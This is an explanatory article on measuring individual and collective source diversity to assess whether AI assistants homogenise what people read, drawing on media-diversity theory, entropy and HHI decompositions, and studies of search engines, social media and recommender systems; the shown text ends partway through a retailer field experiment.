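# Individual and collective source diversity as measures of homogenisation by AI assistants

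## What are individual and collective source diversity, and why do they matter?

Individual and collective source diversity measure how widely people's information is spread across publishers or websites. Individual source diversity describes what one person encounters, usually averaged over many people. Collective source diversity describes what a whole population encounters when everyone's exposure is pooled. Researchers have applied such measures to television, search engines and social media. The measures are now relevant to AI assistants, meaning chatbots such as ChatGPT and search features such as Google's AI Overviews that answer questions in their own text, often after retrieving web pages. A common worry about assistants is homogenisation, meaning that people become more alike in what they encounter. Both measures are needed because this can happen even while each person encounters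 more sources than before.

Suppose four people each read a different newspaper, then all switch to an assistant that gives each of them news from the same two of those papers, in equal parts. Each person now has two sources instead of one, so individual source diversity has doubled. The group now gets news from two papers instead of four, so collective source diversity has halved. Overlap between users, the extent to which two people are exposed to the same sources, has gone from zero to complete.

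In this example, a survey of how many newspapers each person sees would correctly show an improvement, while a count of the newspapers that still have readers would correctly show a loss. Individuals can also gain sources without the group losing any. If the assistant had given people different pairs (papers A and B to one person, B and C to the next, then C and D, then D and A), everyone would have two sources and the group would still reach all four. The outcome depends on how much people's sources differ from one another, and an exact formula relates that difference to the gap between the two measures.

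### Where the distinction comes from

Media researchers drew this distinction for television. American regulation of electronic media rested on the metaphor of a marketplace of ideas. In *Rethinking Program Diversity Assessment*, the communications-policy scholar Philip Napoli (1997) pointed out that the metaphor assumes not only a varied supply but also audiences who expose themselves to that variety. Conventional assessments had largely left out exposure. Napoli proposed a way to measure it and tried it on 1995 Nielsen data for prime-time television. In *Deconstructing the diversity principle*, Napoli (1999) split media diversity into source, content and exposure. The legal scholar Natali Helberger (2011), in *Diversity by design*, also distinguishes supply from exposure, calling them "diversity as sent" and "diversity as received".

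Napoli further divides exposure diversity into horizontal and vertical forms, which correspond to collective and individual diversity. *The Unified Framework of Media Diversity*, Loecherbach, Moeller and colleagues' 2020 review of 206 articles, reproduces the definitions from page 26 of Napoli's 1999 article. Horizontal exposure diversity is the "distribution of audiences across all available content options", and vertical exposure diversity is the "diversity of content consumption within individual audience members". Napoli defined both over content rather than publishers, but the same distinction applies to publishers. Researchers at Indiana University have since computed both kinds of diversity from records of web clicks.

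"Source" has been defined in different ways. In Napoli's scheme, source diversity belongs to the supply side and concerns who owns the channels, produces the programmes and works in the newsroom. Loecherbach and colleagues also record a 1996 definition in which sources are the people a news story draws on. As applied to assistants, individual and collective source diversity measure exposure rather than supply, and use the publisher as their unit.

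Measures of supply and exposure can give different results. In the example, all four newspapers still exist after the switch, so a supply measure would show no change. The US communications regulator, the FCC, asked in 2010 whether it should assess diversity from the "demand side". Napoli (2011), in *Diminished, Enduring, and Emergent Diversity Policy Concerns in an Evolving Media Environment*, observed that doing so could have dramatic consequences, since most available content attracts so few people that it would barely register. Researchers have been slow to adopt exposure measures. Of the 206 articles in the review, which covers 1998 to 2018, 142 looked only at supply, 40 only at exposure and 16 at both.

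Studies of exposure often measure only how diverse each person's sources are. Slaets, Verhoest and colleagues (2020), in *Fragmentation, homogenisation or segmentation?*, collected week-long diaries from 460 Flemish adults aged 25 to 45 and found that close to 60% used between three and six news titles or channels, which they judged relatively diverse. But the figure could be the same whether these people all used the same five titles or neighbours had no title in common.

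### Putting a number on spread

Counting sources ignores how much people use each one. Someone who reads one newspaper daily and glances at another twice a year has two sources by count but, in practice, about one. Slaets and colleagues use the researcher Andy Stirling's division of diversity into variety (how many kinds of thing there are), balance (how much of each) and disparity (how different the kinds are). *Platforms and Exposure Diversity* (Ranaivoson and Domazetovikj, 2023) lists entropy and the Herfindahl–Hirschman index as "dual indexes" because each combines variety with balance.

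If $p_i$ is the share of exposure that goes to source $i$, entropy is $H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$, measured in bits. It is zero when all exposure goes to one source and highest when all sources have equal shares.

- Two equal shares give 1 bit.
- Shares of 50%, 25% and 25% give 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.5 bits.

Entropy is easier to picture when converted from bits into an effective number of sources, which is the number of equally used sources that would have the same entropy. This number is $2^H$ with the base-2 logarithm above or $e^H$ with natural logarithms, and both give the same result.

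- An entropy of 1 bit corresponds to 2 effective sources.
- An entropy of 1.5 bits corresponds to about 2.8, slightly under three because one source dominates.

The Herfindahl–Hirschman index, or HHI, is the sum of the squared shares, $\sum_i p_i^2$. A higher value means more concentration and less diversity. Some authors report it on a scale from 0 to 1 and others from 0 to 10,000.

- Two equal shares give 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, or 5,000.
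- Shares of 50%, 25% and 25% give 0.375, or 3,750.

Squaring makes small shares negligible, so the HHI hardly changes when many minor websites appear or disappear. Entropy is more sensitive to them.

The Gini coefficient, often used to measure income inequality, can also measure inequality between sources. It is the average gap between the shares of any two sources, divided by twice the average share. Zero means that all sources have equal shares, and values near 1 mean that a few sources out of many account for nearly everything.

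- Shares of 50%, 25% and 25% give about 0.17.
- Add a fourth source that was available but that nobody used, and the coefficient rises to about 0.38.

Applied to the four people, with all four newspapers counted in the Gini coefficient whether or not anybody reads them, the indices come out like this:

| | One newspaper reader | Four newspaper readers, pooled | One assistant user | Four assistant users, pooled |
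|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy (bits) | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Effective number of sources | 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| HHI (0 to 1) | 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.75 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The Gini coefficient agrees with the other indices only because the list still includes the two abandoned papers. Without them, the assistant users' pool scores 0, the same as the newspaper readers' pool, despite containing half as many papers. Anyone comparing Gini coefficients across studies therefore has to check which sources each study includes. None of these indices measures disparity, so two near-identical tabloids count for as much as a tabloid and a medical journal.

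### What counts as a source for an assistant

A newspaper reader's source is obvious, but a question to an assistant can produce three separate lists of sources. Retrieved sources are the pages the assistant fetches while preparing its answer. Cited sources are the pages it shows as references. Opened sources are the pages the user then visits. Each of these visits is a referral, which is a visit to a website from a link in an assistant or search engine.

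Counting the sources an assistant cites can give a different result from counting the sources people visit. Suppose four people ask the same question, the assistant cites the same four publishers to each of them, and each person opens one link, to a different publisher. If we count citations, each person has four sources and overlap is complete. If we count visits, each person has one source and there is no overlap. The pool contains four equally used publishers in both cases, so collective diversity is the same, but individual diversity is four times higher when we count citations.

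Each list is an imperfect measure of exposure. Opened pages come closest to what media researchers meant by the term, but counting them would record zero exposure for a person who reads only the assistant's answer, even though that person has still taken in material from somewhere. Counting retrieved pages overstates exposure, since the assistant may fetch a page and use nothing from it. Users can see citations, but a cited page may not have shaped the answer, and an answer can also rest on what the model learned in training, with no page attached. The unit of counting is a smaller problem, since one publisher can own several domains and several publishers can carry the same agency story.

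### Is overlap good or bad?

The best-known worry about online information treats overlap in what people see as something to protect. The activist Eli Pariser coined the term "filter bubble" for the individual universe of information that personalising algorithms build around each user. In a passage published by Outlook Business as *Cause for Concern*, Pariser presents the bubble as new mainly because each person is alone in it. People have always favoured media that match their interests, but the viewers of a golf channel at least share a frame of reference. Without that, the bubble becomes "a centrifugal force, pulling us apart". Nieman Reports' *Links that Bind Us* quotes the political conclusion that democracy needs "a shared view of the world we cohabit".

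The legal scholar Cass Sunstein reached a similar position a decade earlier. According to Harvard Magazine's *The Internet*, Sunstein holds that a healthy democracy needs both unchosen encounters with diverse ideas and "shared communications experiences that unify people across differences". The first need roughly corresponds to individual diversity and the second to overlap. Newspapers, magazines and broadcasters used to supply both. The philosopher Thomas Nagel explains the connection to democracy in *Information Cocoons*, a review of Sunstein's book *Republic.com* in the London Review of Books. In Sunstein's conception, democracy not only adds up private preferences but also requires people to persuade one another, so they need a common place to argue. By this standard, the four assistant users are better off than the four newspaper readers in both respects.

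One objection is that much of the broadcast era's common culture was made by and for majorities, so returning to it would suit some people better than others. Another is that the problem may be overstated, since Ranaivoson and Domazetovikj found little empirical support in the literature for strong worries about filter bubbles. Common sources may still have value, but the lack of evidence that people have grown apart weakens the case for more overlap as a remedy.

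The opposite worry is older, and Slaets and colleagues trace this "homogenisation thesis" to the Frankfurt School, a group of critical theorists active from the 1930s. It holds that mass production needs mass consumption, so media companies make what appeals to everyone and diversity falls. They contrast this with customisation, the economic logic behind fragmentation. An assistant can combine the two by writing a different answer for every user while drawing all the answers from the same few publishers.

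The recent form of the worry is called algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The analogy is with farming, where a single pathogen can destroy a field of identical plants. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) begin with the complaint that people increasingly enjoy the same songs and films, but their model concerns hiring. Two firms each hire one candidate from a common pool, in random order. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or use an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. If both use the algorithm, the firm that hires second must take the next candidate on the same list. A separate human ranking would be less accurate, but it would assess the remaining candidates afresh, with its own errors. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under two conditions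 on the rankings, there is always some algorithm more accurate than the human evaluators that each firm does best to adopt whatever the other does, even though the total quality of the hires would be higher if both firms used human evaluators.

The simpler point about correlated failure carries over to news, but the theorem itself does not. The theorem depends on the fact that only one firm can hire a given candidate, whereas any number of people can read the same article. Even for hiring, the danger may be modest. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a tight bound on the welfare loss in one class of hiring market and finds no grave risk to overall welfare there, but it leaves other models of monoculture open.

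Suppose each of the four readers' newspapers misses an important story one time in ten, independently of the others, and the assistant passes on whatever either of its two papers reports. A newspaper reader misses the story with probability 0.1, and all four miss it with probability 0.1⁴, or one in ten thousand. Assistant users miss it only when both papers do, with probability 0.01, and they all miss it together because they rely on the same two papers. Using the assistant therefore makes each person ten times less likely to miss the story, but it makes the group a hundred times more likely to have no one who can tell the others about it.

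*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) formalises this kind of pattern as outcome homogenisation. Its standard case is a job applicant whom every employer rejects. Bommasani and colleagues divide the observed rate of such total failures by the rate expected if the employers' failures were independent, so a value of 1 means no homogenisation beyond chance. If the news story takes the applicant's place and the readers take the employers' place, the newspaper readers score 1 and the assistant users score a million (0.01 divided by 0.01⁴). The second score is so large partly because the assistant is accurate, which makes the expected rate of joint failure tiny. Bommasani and colleagues designed the ratio to separate homogenisation from accuracy, so that good average performance would not hide the cases everyone gets wrong.

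In their experiments, sharing training data reliably made outcomes more homogeneous on three datasets from research on algorithmic fairness. Sharing a foundation model, a large general model that developers adapt to many tasks, had mixed effects that depended on how the model was adapted. By analogy, two assistants built on the same underlying model do not necessarily leave out the same things, so researchers need to measure whether they do.

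So researchers who find more overlap between users can reasonably call it a benefit or a harm. Someone who follows Sunstein will note that the users now have facts in common to argue about, and that each may see more than before. Someone worried about monoculture will note that an error in either of the assistant's two papers now reaches everyone, and that two other newsrooms that might have caught it have lost their readers. They disagree partly about facts, such as how often the common sources are wrong and whether people pass on what they read, but also about what diversity is for, which more data on overlap will not settle.

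Loecherbach and colleagues criticise the assumption that more diversity is always better and describe four normative frameworks in the literature, each with its own benchmark. In liberal-aggregative theories, the benchmark is how well the media mirror society, so the test would be whether the assistant's two papers reflect the range of opinion in the population. In liberal-individual theories, it is whether consumers are satisfied and free to choose, so the switch may not be a problem. In deliberative theories, it is whether public debate includes all perspectives. The common reading would count as a benefit, but it would also matter whose arguments were lost with the other two papers. In adversarial theories, it is the share of attention that reaches minority voices, so if the two abandoned papers were the small dissenting ones, overlap among the remaining readers would not make up for the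 loss.

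## How can one person's range widen while the population's narrows?

When the four newspaper readers switched to an assistant, the number of sources each person used doubled, while the number used across the group halved. Researchers who study recommender systems, the software that suggests products, songs or articles to each user, call this combination the "diversity paradox". *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) notes that some studies find it, while others find that individuals' range narrows too. *Recent Advances in Diversified Recommendation* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2019) gives a simple example in which a system recommends the same five distinct items to everyone. Each person's list is varied, but the whole population sees only five items from the catalogue.

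Collective diversity depends on how widely each person ranges and on how much people differ from one another. An assistant can widen everyone's range while making people more alike. The population's range then narrows if the convergence outweighs the widening, a comparison that can be made exact using entropy.

### From individual entropy to pooled entropy

Let $w_u$ be user $u$'s share of the population's exposure, and let $p_{i|u}$ be the share of that user's exposure that goes to source $i$. Source $i$'s share of the population's exposure is then $p_i = \sum_u w_u\, p_{i|u}$.

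Entropy is the average rarity of the sources people encounter, weighted by exposure. A source with share $p$ of the exposure has a rarity of $\log_2(1/p)$ bits, so a source with half the exposure has a rarity of 1 bit, one with a quarter has 2 bits and one with an eighth has 3.

How rare a source is depends on whose shares set the standard. A small gardening website is rare in the pool, but for someone who reads nothing else it is not rare at all. Pooled entropy applies the pool's standard to everybody's reading:

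$$H_{\text{pool}} = \sum_u w_u \sum_i p_{i|u} \log_2 \frac{1}{p_i}$$

The inner sum is the average rarity, in the pool, of what user $u$ reads. *How to partition diversity* (2014) uses a more general version of this quantity to work out how much each part of an ecological community adds to the diversity of the whole. Average individual entropy has the same form, except that it judges each person's reading by that person's own shares:

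$$H_{\text{ind}} = \sum_u w_u \sum_i p_{i|u} \log_2 \frac{1}{p_{i|u}}$$

Subtracting the individual average from the pooled figure leaves

$$H_{\text{pool}} - H_{\text{ind}} = \sum_u w_u \sum_i p_{i|u} \log_2 \frac{p_{i|u}}{p_i} = I$$

The difference $I$ is the mutual information between user and source, which is the number of bits by which knowing the user reduces the uncertainty about the source. It is zero if all users divide their reading among sources in the same way, and as large as the users' weights allow if no two users share a source.

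Before the switch, each of the four readers' newspapers has a rarity of 2 bits in the pool and zero for its own reader, so all 2 bits of pooled entropy are mutual information. After the switch, pooled entropy and average individual entropy are both 1 bit, so mutual information is zero.

$I$ can never be negative because entropy is concave, meaning that mixing several sets of shares never gives less entropy than the sets had on average (Jost, 2006, *Entropy and diversity*).

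### Alpha, beta and gamma

Because entropies add, effective numbers of sources multiply. Raising 2 to the power of each term gives

$$2^{H_{\text{pool}}} = 2^{H_{\text{ind}}} \times 2^{I}$$

or, in words, collective diversity equals individual diversity times a between-user factor.

Ecologists call these quantities gamma, alpha and beta diversity, terms Robert Whittaker introduced in 1960 to describe vegetation. Tuomisto (2017) defines gamma as the total diversity of a region, alpha as the mean diversity of its subunits, and beta as the factor that connects them. The scheme can be applied to media by treating users as the subunits and sources as the species.

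Beta is 1 when all users have identical shares. With $N$ equally active users, it reaches its maximum of $N$ when no two have a source in common. A population with a beta of 3 is as varied as three equal groups whose reading never overlaps.

Four arrangements of the four users, all equally active and dividing their reading equally among their sources, cover the extremes:

| Arrangement | Individual diversity (alpha) | Between-user factor (beta) | Collective diversity (gamma) |
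|---|---|---|---|
| One each: everyone reads a different source | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Same two: everyone gets the same two sources | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Same four: everyone reads the same four sources | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Same one: everyone gets the same single source | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The original switch to the assistant is the move from "one each" to "same two". Individual diversity doubles, but beta falls to a quarter of its old value, so collective diversity halves.

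From "one each" to "same four", individual diversity quadruples and beta again falls to a quarter of its value, so the diversity of the pool stays the same. A measure of the pool alone would not show that four people who had no reading in common now read the same sources.

In the reverse case, everyone starts with all four sources and ends with one, a different one for each person. This is a pure case of Pariser's filter bubble, yet collective diversity remains 4. A regulator who monitored only each newspaper's total audience could miss this change.

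When users move from "one each" to "same one", each person's range stays at one source, but the pool shrinks from four sources to one purely because the users converge. The move from "same four" to "same two" halves both measures while beta stays at 1. These users lose sources but do not become more alike, because their sources were already identical.

Since beta is never below 1, collective diversity is never below average individual diversity. Collective diversity falls while individual diversity rises exactly when beta shrinks by a larger factor than individual diversity grows. For instance, if each person's effective number of sources grows by half, the pool narrows only if beta falls by more than a third. In the earlier arrangement where everyone gets a different pair of papers, the two changes cancel out. Compared with "one each", individual diversity doubles, beta halves from 4 to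 2, and the pool still has four effective sources.

Populations also differ in how much collective diversity they can lose in this way. The pool cannot become narrower than its average member, so if individual diversity does not fall, collective diversity can shrink by at most a factor of the population's initial beta. In a country where everyone watches the same two channels equally, beta is already 1, and giving people more sources can only widen the pool. An audience scattered over thousands of specialist websites could lose far more of its collective diversity.

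### Averaging without breaking the link

The multiplication works only if the individual average is computed from entropies and uses the same weights as the pool. Either condition is easy to get wrong.

Individual diversity should be calculated by averaging people's entropies and then converting the result to an effective number. Suppose one person reads a single website and another, equally active, divides their reading equally among 100 others. Their average entropy converts to an individual diversity of 10. The pool's effective number is only 20, because one website has half of all the exposure, so beta is 2. Averaging the two people's effective numbers directly would give 50.5, which is impossible because the average person can't range more widely than the population. Jost makes this point in reply to critics who objected that alpha could exceed gamma, and finds no theoretical justification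 for averaging effective numbers directly.

Mismatched weights can cause the same illusion. Suppose one person does 90% of the reading, all in one newspaper, and another does the remaining 10%, spread equally over 16 other papers. If the two people count equally, average individual entropy is 2 bits, or 4 effective sources. If every article counts equally in the pool, the pool has only about 1.8 effective sources. When both measures are weighted by reading volume, individual diversity is about 1.3 and beta about 1.4, and their product matches the pool's 1.8.

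Equal weights suit questions about the typical person, and volume weights suit questions about the typical item read. But with volume weights, the pool can narrow without anyone changing sources. If one of the four newspaper readers starts to account for 70% of all reading, with 10% for each of the others, collective diversity falls from 4 to about 2.6. A few people who use an assistant very heavily could have the same effect.

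Published figures for individuals and populations are often not exactly comparable. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports the effective number of topics, rather than publishers, for individual Washington Post readers and for the whole audience. The individual figure is an unweighted mean of the effective numbers for readers who consumed at least two items. The audience figure pools all measured consumption, so heavy readers count for more. Dividing the audience figure by the individual one therefore gives only a rough estimate of beta.

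The fraction of the population's diversity that one person has should be calculated as a ratio of effective numbers, not as average individual entropy divided by pooled entropy. Jost illustrates the difference with two imaginary bird communities, one in Costa Rica and one in Indonesia, each with 50 equally common species and no shared species. Each community has half the total diversity, and the ratio of effective numbers is 0.5, but the ratio of entropies is 0.85. Two people who each visit 50 websites equally often, with no overlap, would also have an entropy ratio of 0.85 and look very similar. The distortion grows with diversity, so it matters more for web browsing than for newspapers.

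### What a pooled HHI can and cannot show

Studies of markets and web traffic often report the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) instead of entropy. The HHI has its own version of the link between individual and collective diversity, which is easiest to see if we treat the index as the chance that two items drawn at random come from the same source.

Take a pool of $N$ equally active users and draw two items from it. With probability $1/N$, both items belong to the same person, and the chance that they match is that person's own HHI. Otherwise they belong to two different people, $u$ and $v$, and the chance of a match is the overlap between those two, $O_{uv} = \sum_i p_{i|u}\, p_{i|v}$. Averaging over everyone gives

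$$\text{HHI}_{\text{pool}} = \frac{1}{N}\,\overline{\text{HHI}}_{\text{ind}} + \left(1 - \frac{1}{N}\right)\overline{O}$$

where the bars denote averages over users and over pairs of users.

The same result follows from algebra. The appendix to Jost (2007), *Partitioning diversity into independent alpha and beta components*, gives the pooled sum of squares as the sum over sources of the squared weighted average share. With equal weights, expanding each square produces $N$ terms in which a user's share is multiplied by itself, which make up the individual HHIs, and $N(N-1)$ terms in which it is multiplied by another user's share, which make up the overlaps. Each term has a factor of $1/N^2$.

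For the "one each" arrangement, the average individual HHI is 1 and the average overlap is 0, so the pooled HHI is ¼ × 1 + ¾ × 0 = 0.25. For "same two", the average individual HHI and the average overlap are both 0.5, so the pooled HHI is also 0.5.

With four users, the individual term has a quarter of the weight in the pooled HHI. With a million users, it can add at most 0.000001, and the rest comes from overlap between users. For example, one population of 10,000 people might be divided into four equal groups, each reading only a different newspaper, while in another population of the same size everyone reads the same four newspapers equally. The pooled HHI is 0.25 in both cases, so it cannot distinguish the two populations on its own. The average individual HHI is 1 in the divided population and 0.25 in the other, but this fourfold difference contributes less than 0.0001 to the pooled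 figure, and a tiny difference in overlap offsets it.

Even the average overlap would not separate the two populations, since it is almost exactly 0.25 in both. In the population divided into four camps, about a quarter of pairs match perfectly and the rest have nothing in common. In the other, every pair has an overlap of only 0.25 despite identical reading, because overlap in this sense falls as people spread their reading more widely. Dividing average overlap by average individual HHI corrects for this, giving about 0.25 for the four camps and 1 for the people with identical reading. For two equally active users, this ratio is the Morisita–Horn index, one of the similarity measures that Jost's 2006 paper derives from effective numbers.

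In *AI Search as an Information Intermediary*, Shi, Gu and Zhu (2026) calculated the HHI of the websites that US households reached from ChatGPT and from Google. For all households pooled, it was 0.0055 for ChatGPT and 0.0191 for Google. Within a single household's week, the average was about 0.07 for both services, and among households that followed more links it was higher for ChatGPT. The lower pooled figure for ChatGPT is therefore not evidence that each household reached a wider range of sites. Shi and colleagues rescale the index so that equal shares always give zero, which means the formula above fits their figures only approximately. The contrast is still what one would expect if different households use ChatGPT to reach different websites.

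Unequal activity complicates the HHI more than it does entropy. If user $u$ has a share $w_u$ of all exposure, their own HHI enters the pooled HHI with weight $w_u^2$. A user with 30% of the exposure would contribute 0.09 times their own HHI, however many other users there were. There is also no agreed way to average the individual HHIs when activity is unequal. With the weights from Jost's 2007 appendix, an example with two very unequal communities has an average within-community diversity (alpha) of 1.868 effective species but a pooled diversity (gamma) of 1.865. Entropy with matching weights never makes the average exceed the pooled value, so it is the safer choice when a few people account for much of the use.

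Some researchers instead split variance into two parts. *Filter Bubble or Homogenization?* (2024) defines intra-user diversity as the variance of the genres each person consumes, averaged across people, and inter-user diversity as the variance between people's average genres. If users are weighted equally, the two add up to the total variance. This approach needs a numerical position for every genre, but unlike entropy and the HHI, it accounts for how different the genres are.

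### Which assistant would produce which change?

Homogenisation corresponds to a fall in beta. A fall in collective diversity is neither necessary nor sufficient for it. If the four newspaper readers all moved to the same eight sources, individual diversity would rise from 1 to 8 and collective diversity from 4 to 8, but their sources would become identical. Conversely, if four people who read the same four papers split into two camps, each reading a single paper, collective diversity would fall from 4 to 2 while beta rose from 1 to 2.

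The direction of beta is certain only when individual and collective diversity move in opposite directions. If individual diversity rises while collective diversity falls, users must have become more alike, and in the reverse case they must have become less alike. When both rise or both fall, the direction of beta depends on the sizes of the changes.

The table pairs each combination with an assistant that could produce it. Inferring the assistant from the numbers is riskier, because beta could also fall if people started asking more similar questions while the software stayed the same. The effect on a person's range also depends on how many sources they read before. An answer with three sources widens the range of someone who used to read one but narrows it for someone who used to read ten.

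| Individual diversity | Collective diversity | Between-user factor (beta) | Assistant that could produce the change | Example with four users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Falls | Must fall | One uniform answer: everyone gets the same few sources | From one each to the same two (individual 1 to 2, collective 4 to 2) |
| Falls | Rises | Must rise | Strong personalisation: each user gets sources that fit their own habits | From the same two to one each (individual 2 to 1, collective 2 to 4) |
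| Falls | Falls | Can go either way | Both: personalised choices from a short list common to all users | From the same four to two camps with one source each (individual 4 to 1, collective 4 to 2) |
| Rises | Rises | Can go either way | Neither: a wide range of sources that varies with the question, not with the user's profile | From the same one to four different pairs (individual 1 to 2, collective 1 to 4) |

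## What did studies of search, social media and recommendations find?

Before AI assistants became common, studies of recommender systems had found all four combinations of rising and falling individual and collective diversity. At a large retailer, customers bought a wider range of film genres while film sales as a whole became more concentrated. On Spotify, individual users' listening became less diverse while listening across the whole audience became more diverse. Another study found that both measures rose, and in a simulation both fell. The systems worked in different ways and the researchers compared them with different alternatives, so these results are not necessarily contradictory.

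Most of that research counts products or categories rather than publishers. Research on search and social media did count websites, and it raises the more basic question of whether a researcher with data on only individual or only collective diversity can infer the other.

### Clicks from search engines and social media

In *Measuring Online Filter Bubbles*, Nikolov, Oliveira and colleagues (2015) used records of web traffic leaving Indiana University's network between October 2006 and May 2010, from a population of more than 100,000 people. They kept the clicks that led from a search engine, a social media site or an email service to another website. This left more than 106 million clicks to almost 7.18 million sites.

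People used some of the three channels much more than others. Among the leading referrers, Google had about 40 times as many clicks as Facebook. Entropy tends to grow with the number of clicks because a larger sample includes more of the rarely visited sites. Search could therefore have looked more diverse just because people used it more. To avoid this, Nikolov and colleagues sampled the same number of clicks from each channel, using 50,000 a month for all websites and 1,000 a month for a separate analysis of nearly 3,500 news sites.

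Social media led to a significantly narrower range of sites than search did, both overall and for news, and the gap barely changed over three and a half years. Email seemed to fall in between, though its range was clearly wider than social media's only for news.

These are all collective measures. To protect privacy, the records contained no user identifiers, so 50,000 clicks could have come from many light users or from fewer heavy ones. To find out whether the result also applied to individuals, Nikolov and colleagues used two datasets that identified users. One held 18 million clicks made in 2006 by half a million users of the AOL search engine. The other held almost 1.3 billion Twitter posts from 2013 and 2014 that contained links. The researchers treated each shared link as a page the user had visited.

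For each day, Nikolov and colleagues took 60 clicks from each of 50 AOL users, then compared the average entropy of each user's clicks with the entropy of all the clicks pooled. They did the same with 10 links from each of 10,000 Twitter users. Days with higher individual diversity also tended to have higher collective diversity, with a correlation of 0.8 in both datasets. They concluded that the "collective social bubble" in the university data probably reflected individual bubbles too. They called this evidence indirect, and acknowledged that collective diversity could in theory be high while individual diversity was low, or the reverse.

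### Why the correlation does not make the measures interchangeable

Some of the correlation between individual and pooled entropy follows from how they are defined. Pooled entropy is average individual entropy plus the mutual information between user and source, so it rises with individual entropy unless mutual information falls by at least as much. If the two terms varied independently from day to day, and the standard deviation of mutual information was three-quarters that of individual entropy, the correlation between individual and pooled entropy would be $1/\sqrt{1 + 0.75^2} = 0.8$. A correlation of this size could therefore arise even if changes in how much users differed were unrelated to changes in how varied each user's sources were.

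A correlation between individual and pooled entropy also doesn't measure the gap between them. If pooled entropy is always 5 bits above individual entropy on one service and always 2 bits above it on another, the correlation within each service is perfect. Yet if people move from the first service to the second and their individual entropy rises from 3 bits to 4, pooled entropy falls from 8 bits to 6. The AOL and Twitter correlations compare days within one service, so they don't show what happens when people move from one service to another, which is the worry about assistants.

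Sample size also accounts for part of the gap between individual and collective diversity. Ten links can lead to at most ten sites, so no Twitter user in the analysis could have an entropy above 3.3 bits, while the pool of 100,000 links could in principle reach 16.6 bits. An AOL user with 60 clicks could reach 5.9 bits, so comparing the gap on AOL with the gap on Twitter would reveal little about which users were more alike.

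### What changed when the data identified users

In a follow-up, *Quantifying Biases in Online Information Exposure*, Nikolov, Lalmas and colleagues (2018) measured individuals directly, using nearly 2.4 billion clicks by 10.5 million users of the Yahoo Toolbar, a browser add-on, from July 2014 to March 2015. Their "homogeneity bias" is one minus the ratio of the entropy of a user's clicks across sites to the highest entropy possible across all the target sites. It is 1 when all of a user's clicks go to one site. They averaged it across users, and for the main comparison they sampled the same number of clicks from each user.

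Search was again the most diverse channel. Email had the highest homogeneity bias of any channel, although it had looked broader than social media in the university's pooled data. Perhaps each person's email leads to a few sites that differ from person to person, which would make email narrow for individuals but fairly broad for the population.

This explanation is less certain because Nikolov and colleagues found that email also had the highest "popularity bias", the extent to which a user's clicks go to prominent sites, as judged by the links pointing to them from elsewhere on the web. People who favour prominent sites are more likely to visit the same ones. The two datasets also come from different populations and years, which could account for the change in ranking. Whatever the cause, email's place in the individual ranking could not have been correctly inferred from the pooled one.

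Among social media sites, Pinterest had the lowest homogeneity bias, YouTube had significantly more, and Facebook had a moderate amount. Because Facebook dominated the traffic, a single figure for "social media" mostly reflected Facebook.

For clicks to news sites, popularity bias rose on every platform and most of the differences between platforms shrank. The exceptions were Google News and Reddit, whose users spread their clicks more evenly across news outlets than users of the other platforms. This surprised Nikolov and colleagues because Google News used people's histories to personalise its selection and let them choose preferred topics and sources. The finding is evidence against the idea that Google News confined each reader to a few outlets, but it doesn't show whether different readers reached the same outlets.

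### How past sales can turn discovery into concentration

Many online shops use a collaborative filter, which recommends products that similar customers have bought or liked, such as Amazon's "Customers who bought this also bought". *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall* (Fleder and Hosanagar, 2009) explains how such a system can introduce each customer to new products and still concentrate sales. The system relies on records of what other customers have done, so it can recommend products that are new to a customer but not products that have no history with anyone, however well they might suit that customer. When a customer buys a recommended product, the purchase is added to those records and makes the system more likely to recommend the same product to the next customer.

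Their simplest model has two products, white and black. Without a recommendation, customers choose white with probability $p$. The system recommends whichever product has sold more so far, and customers follow the recommendation with probability $r$. The next customer therefore buys white with probability $p(1-r) + r$ when white leads and $p(1-r)$ when black leads.

Suppose customers would choose white 70% of the time and follow half of all recommendations. White's market share then settles at either 85% or 35%, depending on which product pulls ahead early, so nobody can know beforehand which product the recommender will turn into a hit. White wins about 73% of the time. In the other 27% of cases, black ends up with 65% of sales, although only 30% of customers would have chosen it without a recommendation.

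Fleder and Hosanagar then simulated a market with 50 consumers and 50 products, each placed on a map of tastes. People start out knowing the mainstream products in the centre and a few close to their own position. A recommendation makes a product permanently known to them and, for that one purchase, more likely to be their choice. The simulation compared a standard collaborative filter with a version that marks down products already popular with everyone, a common practice in the industry. The results are averages over 1,000 runs:

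| | No recommendations | Standard filter | Filter that marks down popular products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient of all sales | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Products known per person | 5.98 | 6.33 | 6.79 |
| Different products bought per person | 1.67 | 1.47 | 1.83 |

Both filters made people aware of more products and made total sales more concentrated. With the standard filter, each person bought fewer different products than before, although customers could truthfully report that the system had introduced them to new things. Only the other filter produced the diversity paradox in actual purchases, with each person buying a wider range of products while total sales became more concentrated. Its effect on total sales was less reliable, since they became less concentrated in 17% of the runs.

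The effect depends on how people respond to recommendations. When recommendations only informed people of products, without making them more tempting, the standard filter raised the Gini coefficient by just 1.4%, and the second filter lowered it by the same amount. The second filter's effect also reversed when customers had a very strong taste for variety, because they ignored suggestions of things they had recently bought and accepted the less familiar ones.

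### A field experiment at a retailer

A simulation can show that a mechanism is possible, but not how often it operates in a real shop. *How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?* (Lee and Hosanagar, 2017) analysed an experiment that one of North America's five largest retailers ran on its Canadian website over two weeks in August 2013. The experiment involved 1,138,238 users and 82,290 products. The retailer randomly assigned some visitors to see a panel headed "People who viewed this item also viewed", others to see the equivalent panel based on purchases, and a control group to see neither.

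Both panels made total views and total purchases more concentrated, and the purchase-based panel had the larger effect. With that panel, the Gini coefficient for purchases was 0.80 in home and pets, compared with 0.68 in the control group, and 0.81 in toys, compared with 0.71. Across the whole shop, the five best-selling subcategories (groups such as "speakers" or "desktop computers") accounted for 14.5% of purchases, compared with 10%.

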